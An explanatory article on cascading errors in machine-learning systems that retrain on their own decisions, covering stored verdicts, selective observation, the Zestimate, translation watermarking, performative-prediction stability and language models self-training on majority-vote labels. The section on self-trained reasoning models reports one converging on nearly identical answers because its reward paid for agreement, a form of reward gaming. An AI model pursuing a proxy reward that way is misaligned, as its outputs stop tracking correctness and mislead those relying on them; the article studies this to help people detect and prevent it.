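# Cascading errors in AI systems that retrain on their own outputs

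## How a system comes to learn from its own decisions

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Operators retrain most models in commercial or public use on more recent records as conditions change, for example when fraudsters change tactics, house prices move or patient populations age. By then the model has been in use for months or years, and its own decisions have helped to produce those records. A *retraining loop* is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data used to train its next version.

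Such loops are common, and many do little harm. They become harmful when an early mistake enters the records as fact, because the next version trains on it and is more likely to repeat it.

### A small fraud screen

Suppose an online shop takes 1,000 card payments a week and wants to stop the fraudulent ones. It has a table of past payments, one per row. Most columns hold *features*: the amount, the age of the customer's account, the delivery country. Another column holds the *label*, which is the recorded answer, "fraud" or "honest". *Training* a model means adjusting it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

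The trained model gives each new payment a *score* between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to be fraud. To turn scores into decisions, the shop picks a *threshold*, say 0.8, and blocks every payment that scores above it. Baumann (2025) describes the same arrangement behind loan, hiring and criminal-risk decisions in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. The basic difficulty in all these cases is that nobody knows the *ground truth* at the moment of decision. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone ever records it.

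Say 20 of the week's payments are fraudulent. The model blocks 65 payments, of which 16 are frauds and 49 are honest. Each of those 49 is a *false positive*. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest payments that the model wrongly blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at this low rate, three quarters of the blocked payments are honest, because honest payments far outnumber frauds.

*Retraining* means training the model again on newer rows, which need labels. The shop could wait for cardholders to dispute charges, or pay someone to call customers. The cheapest method is to label every payment the model blocked "fraud" and the rest "honest". The week's data then contain 65 payments labeled fraud, 49 of them wrongly, and the four frauds the model missed are labeled honest. Because these labels copy the model's own decisions, checking the model against them will show it to be right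 on all 1,000 payments.

### Chains and loops

People speak of errors "cascading" in two situations. In a chain, one decision feeds into the next. For example, a shop blocks a payment, the card processor raises the customer's risk score, and a lender that uses the score refuses a loan. The damage can be serious even if no model retrains. In a loop, a model's decision becomes part of the data used to retrain that model.

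Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, take the distinction between series and feedback connections from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. A series connection passes one system's output to another as input. A feedback connection returns the output to an earlier component of the same system. Retraining alone does not create a feedback connection. If every payment enters the table with its features and true outcome, regardless of the model's decision, the data grow but the decision does not affect which rows are included.

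A chain can become a loop without anyone planning it. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience as engineers at Google to give an early warning about this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model can change how that company trades, and those trades move the market from which a rival company's model learns. They also described "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's output from a file or log without the people who run the model knowing. If the card processor's risk mark reflects the shop's blocks, and the shop buys that mark to use as a feature in its own model, the shop has a hidden loop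 and may not know it.

Sculley and colleagues argued that slow feedback loops are the hardest to catch, because a model that its owners rarely update changes its surroundings gradually. Their paper gives reasoning and examples but no figures on how often these problems occur.

### Three routes back into the data

A system can most simply come to learn from its own decisions through a *stored verdict*, the model's decision saved as if it were ground truth, as the shop does in the fraud screen example. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital version. A model wrongly marks an intensive-care patient as terminally ill, clinicians move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record now matches the model's prediction. Over repeated updates, such errors can produce error amplification, in which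 the model gets worse but its performance measured against the recorded labels may hold steady or even improve.

Even correct labels can also mislead when the system's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, a problem called *selective observation*. A shop that blocks a payment never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Lenders learn about repayment only from the people they lent to, and police forces record more crime where they patrol.

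In the remaining route, the model's output is itself content that later becomes training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a model that suggests tags for photographs. Some users accept the suggestions and post the tagged pictures online, where the developers later collect them for training. For example, the existing pictures might show hospital staff who cannot be identified as doctors or nurses by sight, with two thirds tagged "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier answer will tag every new picture "nurse". If the dataset doubles in this way, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead tags a random two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" also mislabels many people, but it leaves the share at 67%. Where models train on generated text and images, this route can end in model collapse, in which the model loses rare cases and then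 accuracy.

### Five places where a decision can act

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops differently, by which part of the decision process the decision alters. They reviewed 24 papers and found that five types covered the examples.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be judged | A speech assistant understands non-native speakers poorly, they stop using it, and their voices vanish from its data |
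| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A lender grants a loan, and repayment or default moves the borrower's credit score |
| Model | What enters the training set | A hiring model receives evidence of skill only from people whom the firm hired |
| Outcome | What happens afterwards | A borrower rated as risky pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

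The two schemes partly overlap. Selective observation covers both the sampling and model loops. In the sampling loop, the missing people never reach the decision-maker, while in the model loop they do, but the decision-maker never learns how they would have turned out. Stored verdicts and recycled content also fit best under the model loop, since both add a model's output to the training set, although Pagan and colleagues' examples of that loop are all cases of selective observation.

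The outcome loop resembles a stored verdict, but its labels are true, so auditing them will not reveal an error. A borrower whom the interest rate pushed into default really did default, whereas the shop's "fraud" label on an honest payment is false, and one telephone call could show that. Strictly speaking, the intensive-care patient is also an example of the outcome loop, although Adam and colleagues model the case as a label that flips from negative to positive.

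Individual and feature loops match none of the three routes because they operate through the input columns, so a reviewer who audits only labels will miss them.

A loop can also contradict the prediction that started it. In their research review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast self-fulfilling loops with self-negating ones. A hospital model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction was useful, but the record makes it look wrong. A later version trained on that record may rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital may then stop arranging follow-up care for them.

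Some feedback loops correct bias in their starting data. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform predicted each user's interest in an item on a scale from 0 to 1 and recommended the item if the prediction exceeded 0.5. It used only one feature, the share of past recommendations that the user had clicked. In the feature-loop run, both groups were equally interested on average, but the starting data understated the second group's interest by 0.2. As new clicks updated the feature, that bias shrank to roughly zero within 50,000 steps.

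Other loops on the same simulated platform went badly. In a sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps. An outcome loop pushed predictions about 0.2 above users' real interest in one group and about 0.2 below it in the other. The researchers chose all the starting values, so these figures show what can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does. The loop that learned from clicks did better because clicks brought in new evidence of what people liked, while users who had left supplied none.

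### Finding a loop, field by field

In an existing system, the practical place to look is the training table. The questions for each field are who or what wrote the value, when, and whether it would be different if the model had not been there. The answers for six fields in the shop's table follow.

| Field | Who or what wrote it | When | Different without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | The customer, at checkout | Before the score | Rarely; a fraudster who has worked out the threshold may split a large payment |
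| Account age | The shop's database, from the sign-up date | Before the score | Sometimes; a blocked customer may open a new account |
| Blocks in the past 90 days | Earlier runs of the fraud model | Before this score, after previous ones | Yes |
| Processor's risk mark | Another company's model | Before the score | Perhaps; it depends on what the processor receives from the shop |
| Case summary | A text-generating assistant | After a block | Yes; without a block there is no summary |
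| Fraud label | The bank after a dispute, or the shop's software after a block | Weeks later, or at once | For blocked payments, yes |

Only the payment amount is nearly unaffected by the system's earlier decisions. Account age can be affected because an honest customer who opens a second account after a wrongful block appears as a newcomer. If the model treats newcomers as risky, the first mistake makes another more likely. The count of recent blocks carries earlier mistakes forward more directly. It also shows why the "when" question needs care, since the count is set before the present decision but after earlier ones.

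The shop cannot settle the question about the processor's mark from its own records, so someone has to ask the processor. The case summary has a cruder defect, which is that it exists only for blocked payments. Its presence shows that a payment was blocked, so a model that trains on it will learn to recognise blocks instead of fraud.

The label column mixes the model's decisions with what the bank later established. The shop should record these in separate columns and leave the bank's column blank wherever the outcome was never established. Blanks are awkward for training, but they accurately reflect what the shop knows.

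The procedure misses payments that are absent from the table, because an absent row has no fields to question. The same three questions should therefore be asked about the row itself, including what caused this payment to be in the table and whether others would be there too without the model. Comparing the table with a log of every attempted checkout, recorded before the model screens them, will show which payments the model removed. Even that log will not include customers who gave up on the shop altogether.

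Of the three questions, what would have happened without the model is by far the hardest to answer, because nobody observed it. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to decisions or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The shop might let a small random share of payments through and track what happens to them. Where the model has influenced all the data, researchers can sometimes use a sudden change to the model instead, as they have done to study house prices.

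### Zillow's house-price estimate

The American property site Zillow displays an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Buyers and sellers look at it while they settle on a price, and Zillow then uses the prices of completed sales in later estimates. The labels are therefore sale prices that people agreed on after seeing the model's estimate.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, used abrupt changes in Zillow's displayed values, caused by updates to its algorithm, to measure how the estimates affect sale prices. A $10,000 higher estimate raised the expected sale price by about $1,500. In the other direction, a $10,000 higher sale price was associated with a rise of $2,000 or more in the estimates for roughly 25 similar homes.

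Such a loop can escape notice because the natural accuracy check compares the estimate with the eventual sale price, which the estimate has influenced. If an estimate is $10,000 too high and raises the sale price by $1,500, the measured error is only $8,500. In Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model, the algorithm then reports too narrow a range of error, sellers trust it more, sale prices move closer to the estimates, and the range narrows again. Without correction, estimates and sale prices in the model eventually agree perfectly but bear no relation to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

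Malik and Manzoor's market data support the model's two assumptions, that people rely on the estimate and that sales feed back into it, but do not test whether the outcome it predicts occurred. Zillow released a major update in June 2021. Between the three months before it and the three months after, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, while the displayed range widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. Malik and Manzoor think it plausible that the older ranges had been overconfident and that nobody had caught it, but they present this as anecdotal. Adam and colleagues nevertheless cite an earlier version of the work, by Malik alone in 2020, as showing that the Zestimate amplified price errors in the real world.

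The best direct test suggests that errors fade instead of compounding. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) followed homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh and used three 2019 updates to a home-valuation algorithm. An estimate 1% higher before listing led to a listing price 0.733% higher. Once the listing price was fixed, an estimate 1% higher led to a sale price 0.081% higher. The feedback loop therefore exists, but only part of an error carries over at each step, and averaging across comparable homes reduces it further. In a simulation that raised all estimates by an average of 20%, prices returned to normal after about 60 rounds. Fu, Jin and Liu also compared postcodes that the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic had pushed up with postcodes it had pushed down, and the gaps closed within months.

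The two papers disagree less than it seems. Malik and Manzoor also expect an error about a single home to fade. In their model, it is confidence that grows, whereas Fu and colleagues tested prices. Data from three cities over two years also cannot settle the question for the whole country. But on present evidence, the Zestimate is a feedback loop that went largely unexamined, and a poor example of a runaway one. It may even have been beneficial. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* summarises a later study in *Marketing Science*, which found that the American housing market gained from the Zestimate overall.

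### Google's translations of the web

Translation systems of the early 2010s learned from pairs of web pages that carried the same text in two languages, and free translation services were filling the web with such pairs. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, most of them at Google, recognized that a system trained on its own output would reinforce its errors, and that no automatic method could tell machine-translated pages from human work.

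They estimated the scale by collecting page pairs as a training system would and searching the source code for signs of translation plug-ins. In the three worst cases, plug-ins accounted for 50.6% of the Tagalog material paired with English, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. The method would not have detected machine translation pasted into an ordinary page.

Their remedy was a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers cannot see. For each sentence, the system produces up to 100 candidate translations. A secret function turns each candidate into a string of ones and zeros, and the system favours candidates with more ones, as long as quality drops very little. In ordinary text, about half the digits are ones. A document with clearly more than that probably came from the system, and the developers can drop it before retraining. Another version computes the string from runs of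 three to five words instead of whole sentences, so that the watermark survives light editing.

In French, whole-sentence marking identified 85% of the watermarked text by word count, and the sturdier version identified 77%. Both figures allow a loss of 0.2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Across four languages, the sturdier version wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 7.5% of unmarked text. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers did start watermarking translations for this reason, but the 2011 paper describes only the method and its tests, not live use. The watermark can identify only the output of a system that applies it, so pages translated by a competitor's system, or by Google's own before the marking began, would still enter the training data as human work.

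## Estimating whether wrong labels multiply at each retraining

Developers can use watermarks to remove some of a system's own output before they retrain it. Most of the system's stored labels have no watermark, so the wrong ones stay in the training data, and the operator needs to estimate how much harm they will do. The harm depends on how many wrong labels each round of retraining adds and how many of the earlier ones the next version repeats.

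### The first round

Adam and colleagues define error amplification for cases that have a true label and a recorded label. The next version of the model trains on the recorded label. A true positive is always recorded as positive. A true negative is recorded as negative if the model marked it negative. If the model wrongly marked it positive, it is recorded as positive with probability *p* and as negative otherwise.

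The number *p* is the share of the model's mistakes that enter the record as wrong labels. In the fraud screen, *p* is 1 if software records every blocked payment as fraud. If staff phone a random half of the blocked customers and correct the label where the payment was honest, *p* is 0.5. In a hospital, *p* falls when clinicians overrule the model or when a patient survives a wrong decision.

If a model with a false positive rate of 10% classifies 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive and 900 truly negative, it wrongly marks 90 of the negatives as positive. With *p* = 1, all 90 become false labels, and the recorded prevalence (the share of cases with a positive label) rises from 10% to 19%. Almost half of the recorded positives are then false. With *p* = 0.5, 45 become false labels and the recorded prevalence rises to 14.5%.

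The same false positive rate corrupts more records when negatives are more common. A rate of 1% corrupts 0.99% of records if 99% of cases are negative, but only 0.01% if 1% are negative. For this reason, Adam and colleagues do not name a single safe rate for every task.

An operator who sees only the records can work backwards to estimate the number of false labels. In the example with *p* = 1, the table shows 810 negatives. If the model wrongly marks 10% of true negatives as positive, those 810 are the remaining 90%, so there were 900 true negatives, and 90 of them have false labels. This calculation requires a false positive rate measured before the model went into use, on labels it had not affected.

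The definition assumes that only false positives create wrong labels. This is true in the intensive-care case, where a patient who would die under any treatment dies whatever the model predicts, so a missed positive is still recorded correctly. But the shop's cheapest labeling scheme also recorded missed frauds as honest, so the definition does not fit it.

### From one round to the next

Errors grow from one round to the next when a retrained model learns the previous version's mistakes and also makes new ones. Ninety false labels in a single round are not enough to show this. If the next version also wrongly marks 10% of negatives, the next 1,000 cases, 900 of them negative, will produce another 90 false labels, and the problem will persist without growing.

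A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the new version trains only on the latest round and learns its labels perfectly, so it marks every case resembling the first 90 as positive. The operator then sets the threshold so that the model marks 10% of the *recorded* negatives as positive. Among the next 1,000 cases, the model wrongly marks 90 negatives that resemble the first 90 and 10% of the other 810 negatives, 171 in total. The real false positive rate is 19% (171 of 900), although the operator still measures 10%.

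| Round | False labels per 1,000 cases | Real false positive rate | Recorded prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 171 | 19% | 27% |
| 3 | 244 | 27% | 34% |
| 5 | 369 | 41% | 47% |
| 10 | 586 | 65% | 69% |

If *f* is the real false positive rate in one round, the rate in the next is 0.1 + 0.9 × *p* × *f*. The rate climbs towards 100% when *p* = 1 but levels off at about 18% when *p* = 0.5, so correcting half of the errors reduces the eventual rate by far more than half.

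Real systems usually do better than this because they keep some older records and no model learns its labels perfectly, but errors still increase. Adam, Chang and colleagues (*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, 2020) simulated the loop on about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. They too reset the threshold after each update, using partly corrupted labels. The false positive rate on separate test cases started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates.

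The same paper shows why an operator cannot simply stop updating a model. The researchers compared a model they updated every year with one they trained on data up to 1997 and then left alone. The updated model did much better when the labels were correct, but worse with the feedback loop.

### What sped the errors up or slowed them down

In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues varied the design choices one at a time. They trained small neural networks on intensive-care records from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, updated them yearly until 2019, and tested each version on the following year's patients. They also used two lower-stakes datasets, one of 49,000 income records and one of 1,000 credit records. They simulated the label flips in these real records, nearly always with *p* = 1, so the results describe a fully automated worst case.

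The choice of threshold mattered a good deal. A common practice is to pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. The researchers proposed setting a minimum acceptable performance and then picking the threshold with the lowest false positive rate that met it, which gave 0.09. From 2002 onwards, the models with the lower rate performed better on average. In the larger of the two networks tested, they even ended with the better F1 score. An operator with enough past data can also simulate several updates for each candidate threshold before choosing one.

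Model size made no clear difference when the starting false positive rate was 10%. At 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, the simplest model tested, although the network performed better when labels were clean. A more flexible model can fit false labels more closely. Dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), two standard ways to restrain a network, both reduced the deterioration substantially.

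How often to retrain turned out to depend on what happens to the old data. On the income records, updating after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new cases made no significant difference as long as all earlier data stayed in the training set. With a sliding window of 5,000 cases, frequent updates did clearly worse once the original records had dropped out. The 2020 paper found the same on hospital data: retraining on the past year alone was one of the worst options under feedback, even though earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system. (The choice between keeping and discarding old data returns, with different evidence, for generated text and images.)

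Perhaps the most useful comparison tests human correction, using two models that put about the same number of false labels into the first update. One had a false positive rate of 20%, and the simulation corrected a random half of its errors. The other had a stricter threshold, a rate of 10% and no corrections. The model with corrections held up considerably better. A stricter threshold removes only the errors close to it, where the model was already unsure, while random correction also removes some of the confident errors. This is a reason for the shop to telephone a random selection of blocked customers, including those with very high scores, instead of only the borderline ones.

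When simulated clinicians in the 2020 study followed the model only part of the time, its false positive rate also rose more slowly, and its starting rate mattered more than how often the clinicians were wrong. Letting their trust fall as the model got worse helped with one type of model but not with another. The simulation based trust on the false positive rate measured on the original training data, and for the second type that rate fell even as performance on new patients got worse.

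### Removing the bad labels afterwards

Software might be able to find and delete the false labels using *data valuation* methods, which estimate how much each training row helps or harms a model. The simplest, leave-one-out, retrains the model without a given row and checks whether performance on clean validation data improves. Data Shapley averages such comparisons over many subsets of the training data. Adam and colleagues tested both, along with a simple rule that treats the positives with the lowest scores as suspect.

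When the researchers scattered false labels at random through the income data, all three methods found them more often than chance would. The methods did worse on false labels that came from a model's own errors. On the credit data, none of them found those errors more often than chance would.

Adam and colleagues attribute this to the errors being systematic. A random false label stands out, like a payment labelled "fraud" among similar payments labelled "honest". A model makes the same mistake on similar cases, so a false label tends to have neighbours with the same false label. Deleting one barely changes the retrained model, so the valuation method rates that row as harmless. The false labels also match what the model already predicts, which makes them look even more plausible.

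A much cruder remedy worked best on the intensive-care data. It excludes every new case that the model marked positive, correctly or not, from the next training set. Under the definition above, every false label is among those cases, so this removes them all. In the 2020 experiments, it performed almost as well as an ideal "oracle" that removed only the false labels.

Dropping the model's predicted positives also removes correct labels. If the model in the worked example catches 80 of the 100 true positives, dropping its predicted positives removes those 80 along with the 90 false labels, and leaves 810 negatives and 20 positives. The share of positives in the new data falls to 2.4%, so a model trained on them may give scores that are too low, and the operator has to reset the threshold using cases with reliable labels. The model also learns nothing new from the frauds it catches. In the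 shop's original scheme, missed frauds labeled "honest" would remain in the data, because the model never marked them positive.

It is also somewhat unclear how much of the benefit came from removing false labels, because in the 2020 study, dropping predicted positives improved performance on these hospital data even without a feedback loop. Anyone who wants to use the method should first run that comparison on their own data.

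The 2022 paper also tested gentler remedies. One gave less weight to rows that worsened the model's performance on a clean validation set. It ranked second on the intensive-care data, but did worse than ordinary training when there was no feedback loop. Another was a statistical correction that takes little compute and builds the model's known false positive rate into the training procedure. It helped more on the hospital data than on the income data.

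### When retraining settles down

A model can also change its own data in ways other than adding false labels. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case, in which using a model changes the features, the outcomes or both. It analyzes when repeated retraining reaches a *stable point*, a model that would stay the same if retrained on the data it produces.

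Their condition is ε < γ/β. The symbols γ and β describe the *loss*, the number that training minimises, which measures how badly the model fits the data.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters move by a distance *d*, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε × *d*. The paper measures the second distance as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth.
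- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change slightly.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is a bowl with the best model at the bottom, a large γ means a steep bowl, in which a change in the data moves the bottom only a little.

Two models a distance *d* apart produce data that differ by at most ε*d*. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*, which moves the best model by at most βε*d*/γ when the loss has curvature γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the distance shrinks every round, and retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model.

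If it is 1 or more, retraining may fail to settle, though failure is not certain. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model leans towards, so successive versions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not have. For them, the condition indicates which factors matter but does not guarantee that retraining will settle.

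### A loop with one number

The behaviour is easiest to see in a model that estimates a single average by minimising squared error. There β equals γ, and the condition becomes ε < 1. Each round carries over a fraction ε of the previous error and may add a constant new bias *b*:

next error = ε × last error + *b*

With ε = 0.5 and no new bias, an initial error halves each round, for example from 8 to 4 to 2. If every round also adds *b*, the total error approaches *b* + *b*/2 + *b*/4 + … = 2*b*. When ε is below 1, the general formula for this limit is *b*/(1 − ε).

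| Fraction carried over (ε) | What remains of a single error after five rounds | Where a constant bias *b* ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2*b* |
| 0.9 | 59% | 10*b* |
| 1 | 100% | Grows by *b* every round |
| 1.1 | 161% | Grows faster and faster |

The final bias of a slow loop is easy to underestimate from its early rounds. At ε = 0.5, the bias comes within 10% of its final value in four rounds. At ε = 0.9, that takes 22 rounds, and after four the bias is only about a third of its final value.

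The pessimistic label calculation earlier was a loop of this kind, with *b* = 10% and ε = 0.9. It satisfies the stability condition, yet it settles at 10*b*, a false positive rate of 100%. Stability means only that the model stops changing. Perdomo and colleagues also point out that the stable model need not be the best one available. In their example, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the real effect of the feature on the coin, but the forecast with the smallest error is μ/(1 − 2ε).

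*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that an operator can estimate the carry-over from three consecutive versions of a model when each version is a fixed mixture of an outside signal and the previous version. Suppose the average score on a fixed set of payments is 0.300, then 0.340, then 0.364. The changes are 0.040 and 0.024. The second is 0.6 times the first, so the estimated carry-over is 0.6 and the score would level off at 0.400. The calculation fails if fraud is changing over the same months, because the changes in the score then have two causes. Small samples also add noise, so three versions are the bare minimum.

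Training on some data that the model cannot influence reduces the carry-over. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if at least a share *a* of the data in every round is independent of the model, the critical number falls from εβ/γ to (1 − *a*)εβ/γ. In the one-number loop, making half of the data independent cuts the carry-over from 0.9 to 0.45, so a constant bias settles at 1.8*b* instead of 10*b*.

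Hardt shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is stronger than everything else, provided that some signal independent of the model exists and the training procedure shrinks the model's predictions enough each round. In the basic version of his theoretical model, retraining preserves the ranking of cases but not the size of the scores. That may be enough for a video site that only needs to put the better videos first, but it is less useful to a shop that blocks every payment scored above 0.8.

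### Labels that behave like samples

Taori and Hashimoto apply similar reasoning to datasets that gain *m* human-labeled examples and *k* examples labeled by the current model in each round. Suppose training can shift a chosen statistic, such as the share of pictures tagged "nurse", by at most δ from its value in the training data. They prove that the total shift never exceeds δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*, no matter how many rounds follow.

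This is the one-number loop with δ as the new bias and the model-labeled share *k*/(*m* + *k*) as the carry-over. The bias approaches 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model, and 5δ if 80% do.

δ is most likely to be small when the model's labels behave like samples from the training data, as the randomly assigned "nurse" tags did. Labels set by a threshold behave like those of the model that always chose the more likely tag. If one in ten payments with a score of 0.9 is honest, sampling would label about one in ten of them "honest", but a shop that blocks these payments and stores the blocks as labels would mark them all "fraud".

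The experiments mostly support this. In an image-recognition test, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model classified as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Overall accuracy improved in both runs because the growing dataset helped more than the wrong labels hurt. Ordinary classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly can behave like samplers, even if nobody designed them to.

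One task involved describing people in photographs. In the activities the researchers selected, 70% of the people were labeled "female", but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the theorem allows this share to shift past 100%, so it guarantees nothing. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" in 97% of cases when 80% of the labels came from the model and in 95% when half did, so using more human labels slowed the drift very little on this task.

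The contrast was sharpest for text. Taori and Hashimoto had the small language model GPT-2 complete sentences and counted stray quotation marks, a sign of repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable continuation. The 5.7 exceeded the theoretical limit, which the researchers attribute to the search method not being guaranteed to keep δ small. Training the model five times longer lowered the final count from 5.7 to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

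### Language models that mark their own answers

Since 2025, researchers have deliberately built this kind of loop into language model training. Developers normally need an answer key to train a model on mathematics problems. Without one, they can have the model answer each question many times, take the most common answer as the label, and reward the attempts that agree with it. Other methods reward answers in which the model is confident. In either case, the labels are the model's own stored judgments, and the training software produces new ones at every step instead of once a year.

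If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, its majority answer is right, and training towards that answer can make it right nearly every time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, under simple assumptions, the model ends up always giving whichever answer was in the majority at the start. They also trained a model on 25 separate problems, using its confidence as the reward. In 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether or not it was right.

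More votes do not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by a small sample of votes from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Extra votes remove the first kind very quickly but make the second kind more likely. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 40% of the time, one vote gives a wrong label 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes gives one about 98% of the time. Without true answers to check against, a large wrong majority can look highly reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

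The typical result is a real improvement followed by a collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on its own majority votes. On two of three problem sets, its best performance on separate tests matched that of a model trained on true answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 problems, it did as well at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. By the end, the self-trained model was giving nearly the same final answer to every question, which earned the maximum reward because the reward was for agreement among its answers.

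He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with five different self-scoring methods. As agreement rose, the share of rewards matching the true answers fell. Their most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. In a milder case, *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement soon reached its ceiling and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

Direct measurements of label accuracy over several rounds are scarcer. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that estimated label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% in R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. Both systems reward the question-writing model for questions that the other model is unsure about, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.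 Some of the decline therefore comes from harder questions, and the figures do not show that the answering model got worse at the old ones.

A speech experiment gives cleaner evidence because it checked the labels on a fixed validation set. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model labeled recordings for features such as emphasis and then trained on those labels. With 50 passes over the data in each round, the F1 score of the emphasis labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in the run with the fewest human labels. With 10 passes per round, the labels deteriorated much less. This agrees with the older hospital results, in which the models that fitted their labels most closely also deteriorated fastest.

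Self-training does not always lead to collapse. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images without any outside data, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6%. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions written by another model. Its smaller and larger models both improved in the second round. After that, the smaller model improved slightly again, while the larger model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360. These scores measure benchmark performance, not label accuracy, and a few rounds cannot rule out a later decline. By contrast, *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) found that a small model lost accuracy when it trained on its own consensus labels, possibly because its answers were too similar for voting to help.

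Small training sets seem to be safer. He et al. found that a model trained on a small set avoided collapse even when all of its initial majority answers were wrong, apparently because training on a few problems changes the model only locally. In a related test, a model trained on single problems with mostly wrong labels still learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed, so a wrong label on one problem does not necessarily cause errors on others.

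For longer runs, the most promising remedies seem to use information from outside the current model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when performance on it peaks. They also found training more stable when the labels came from a fixed earlier model, because later mistakes could not change those labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtained true answers for selected questions whose labels were likely to be wrong. This greatly reduced collapse, although some runs with no limit on how far the model could drift still failed.

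Other methods look for warning signs in the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues' method makes training more cautious when the vote is split. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it cannot detect when a confident majority is wrong. A program that runs the model's code, or a proof checker that tests its proofs, can reject a wrong answer no matter how many votes it has. This works only where a machine can check the answer, which rules out most decisions about payments, patients and loans.

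## Correcting for outcomes seen only where the system looked

Under selective observation, a lender has repayment records only for the people it accepted. Its model can therefore be badly wrong about everyone else.

A lender that retrains its model on its own loan records can learn from loans that default, but not from refusing applicants who would have repaid. Those applicants never got a loan, so the records contain no outcome for them, and even a careful audit of the records can't reveal the mistake.

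When a system sees outcomes only for the cases it selects, a few unlucky results can make it exclude a good group permanently. Suppose a lender requires an expected repayment rate of at least 80%. It has made ten loans to taxi drivers, whose true rate is 90%, but only seven of the ten repaid. The lender estimates the rate at 70%, stops lending to taxi drivers and never makes the further loans that would correct the estimate. If it instead overestimates a group's repayment rate, it keeps lending to that group and can correct the estimate when it sees the defaults. About 7% of groups with a true rate of 90% would have seven or fewer repayments in their first ten loans, and the lender would wrongly exclude them.

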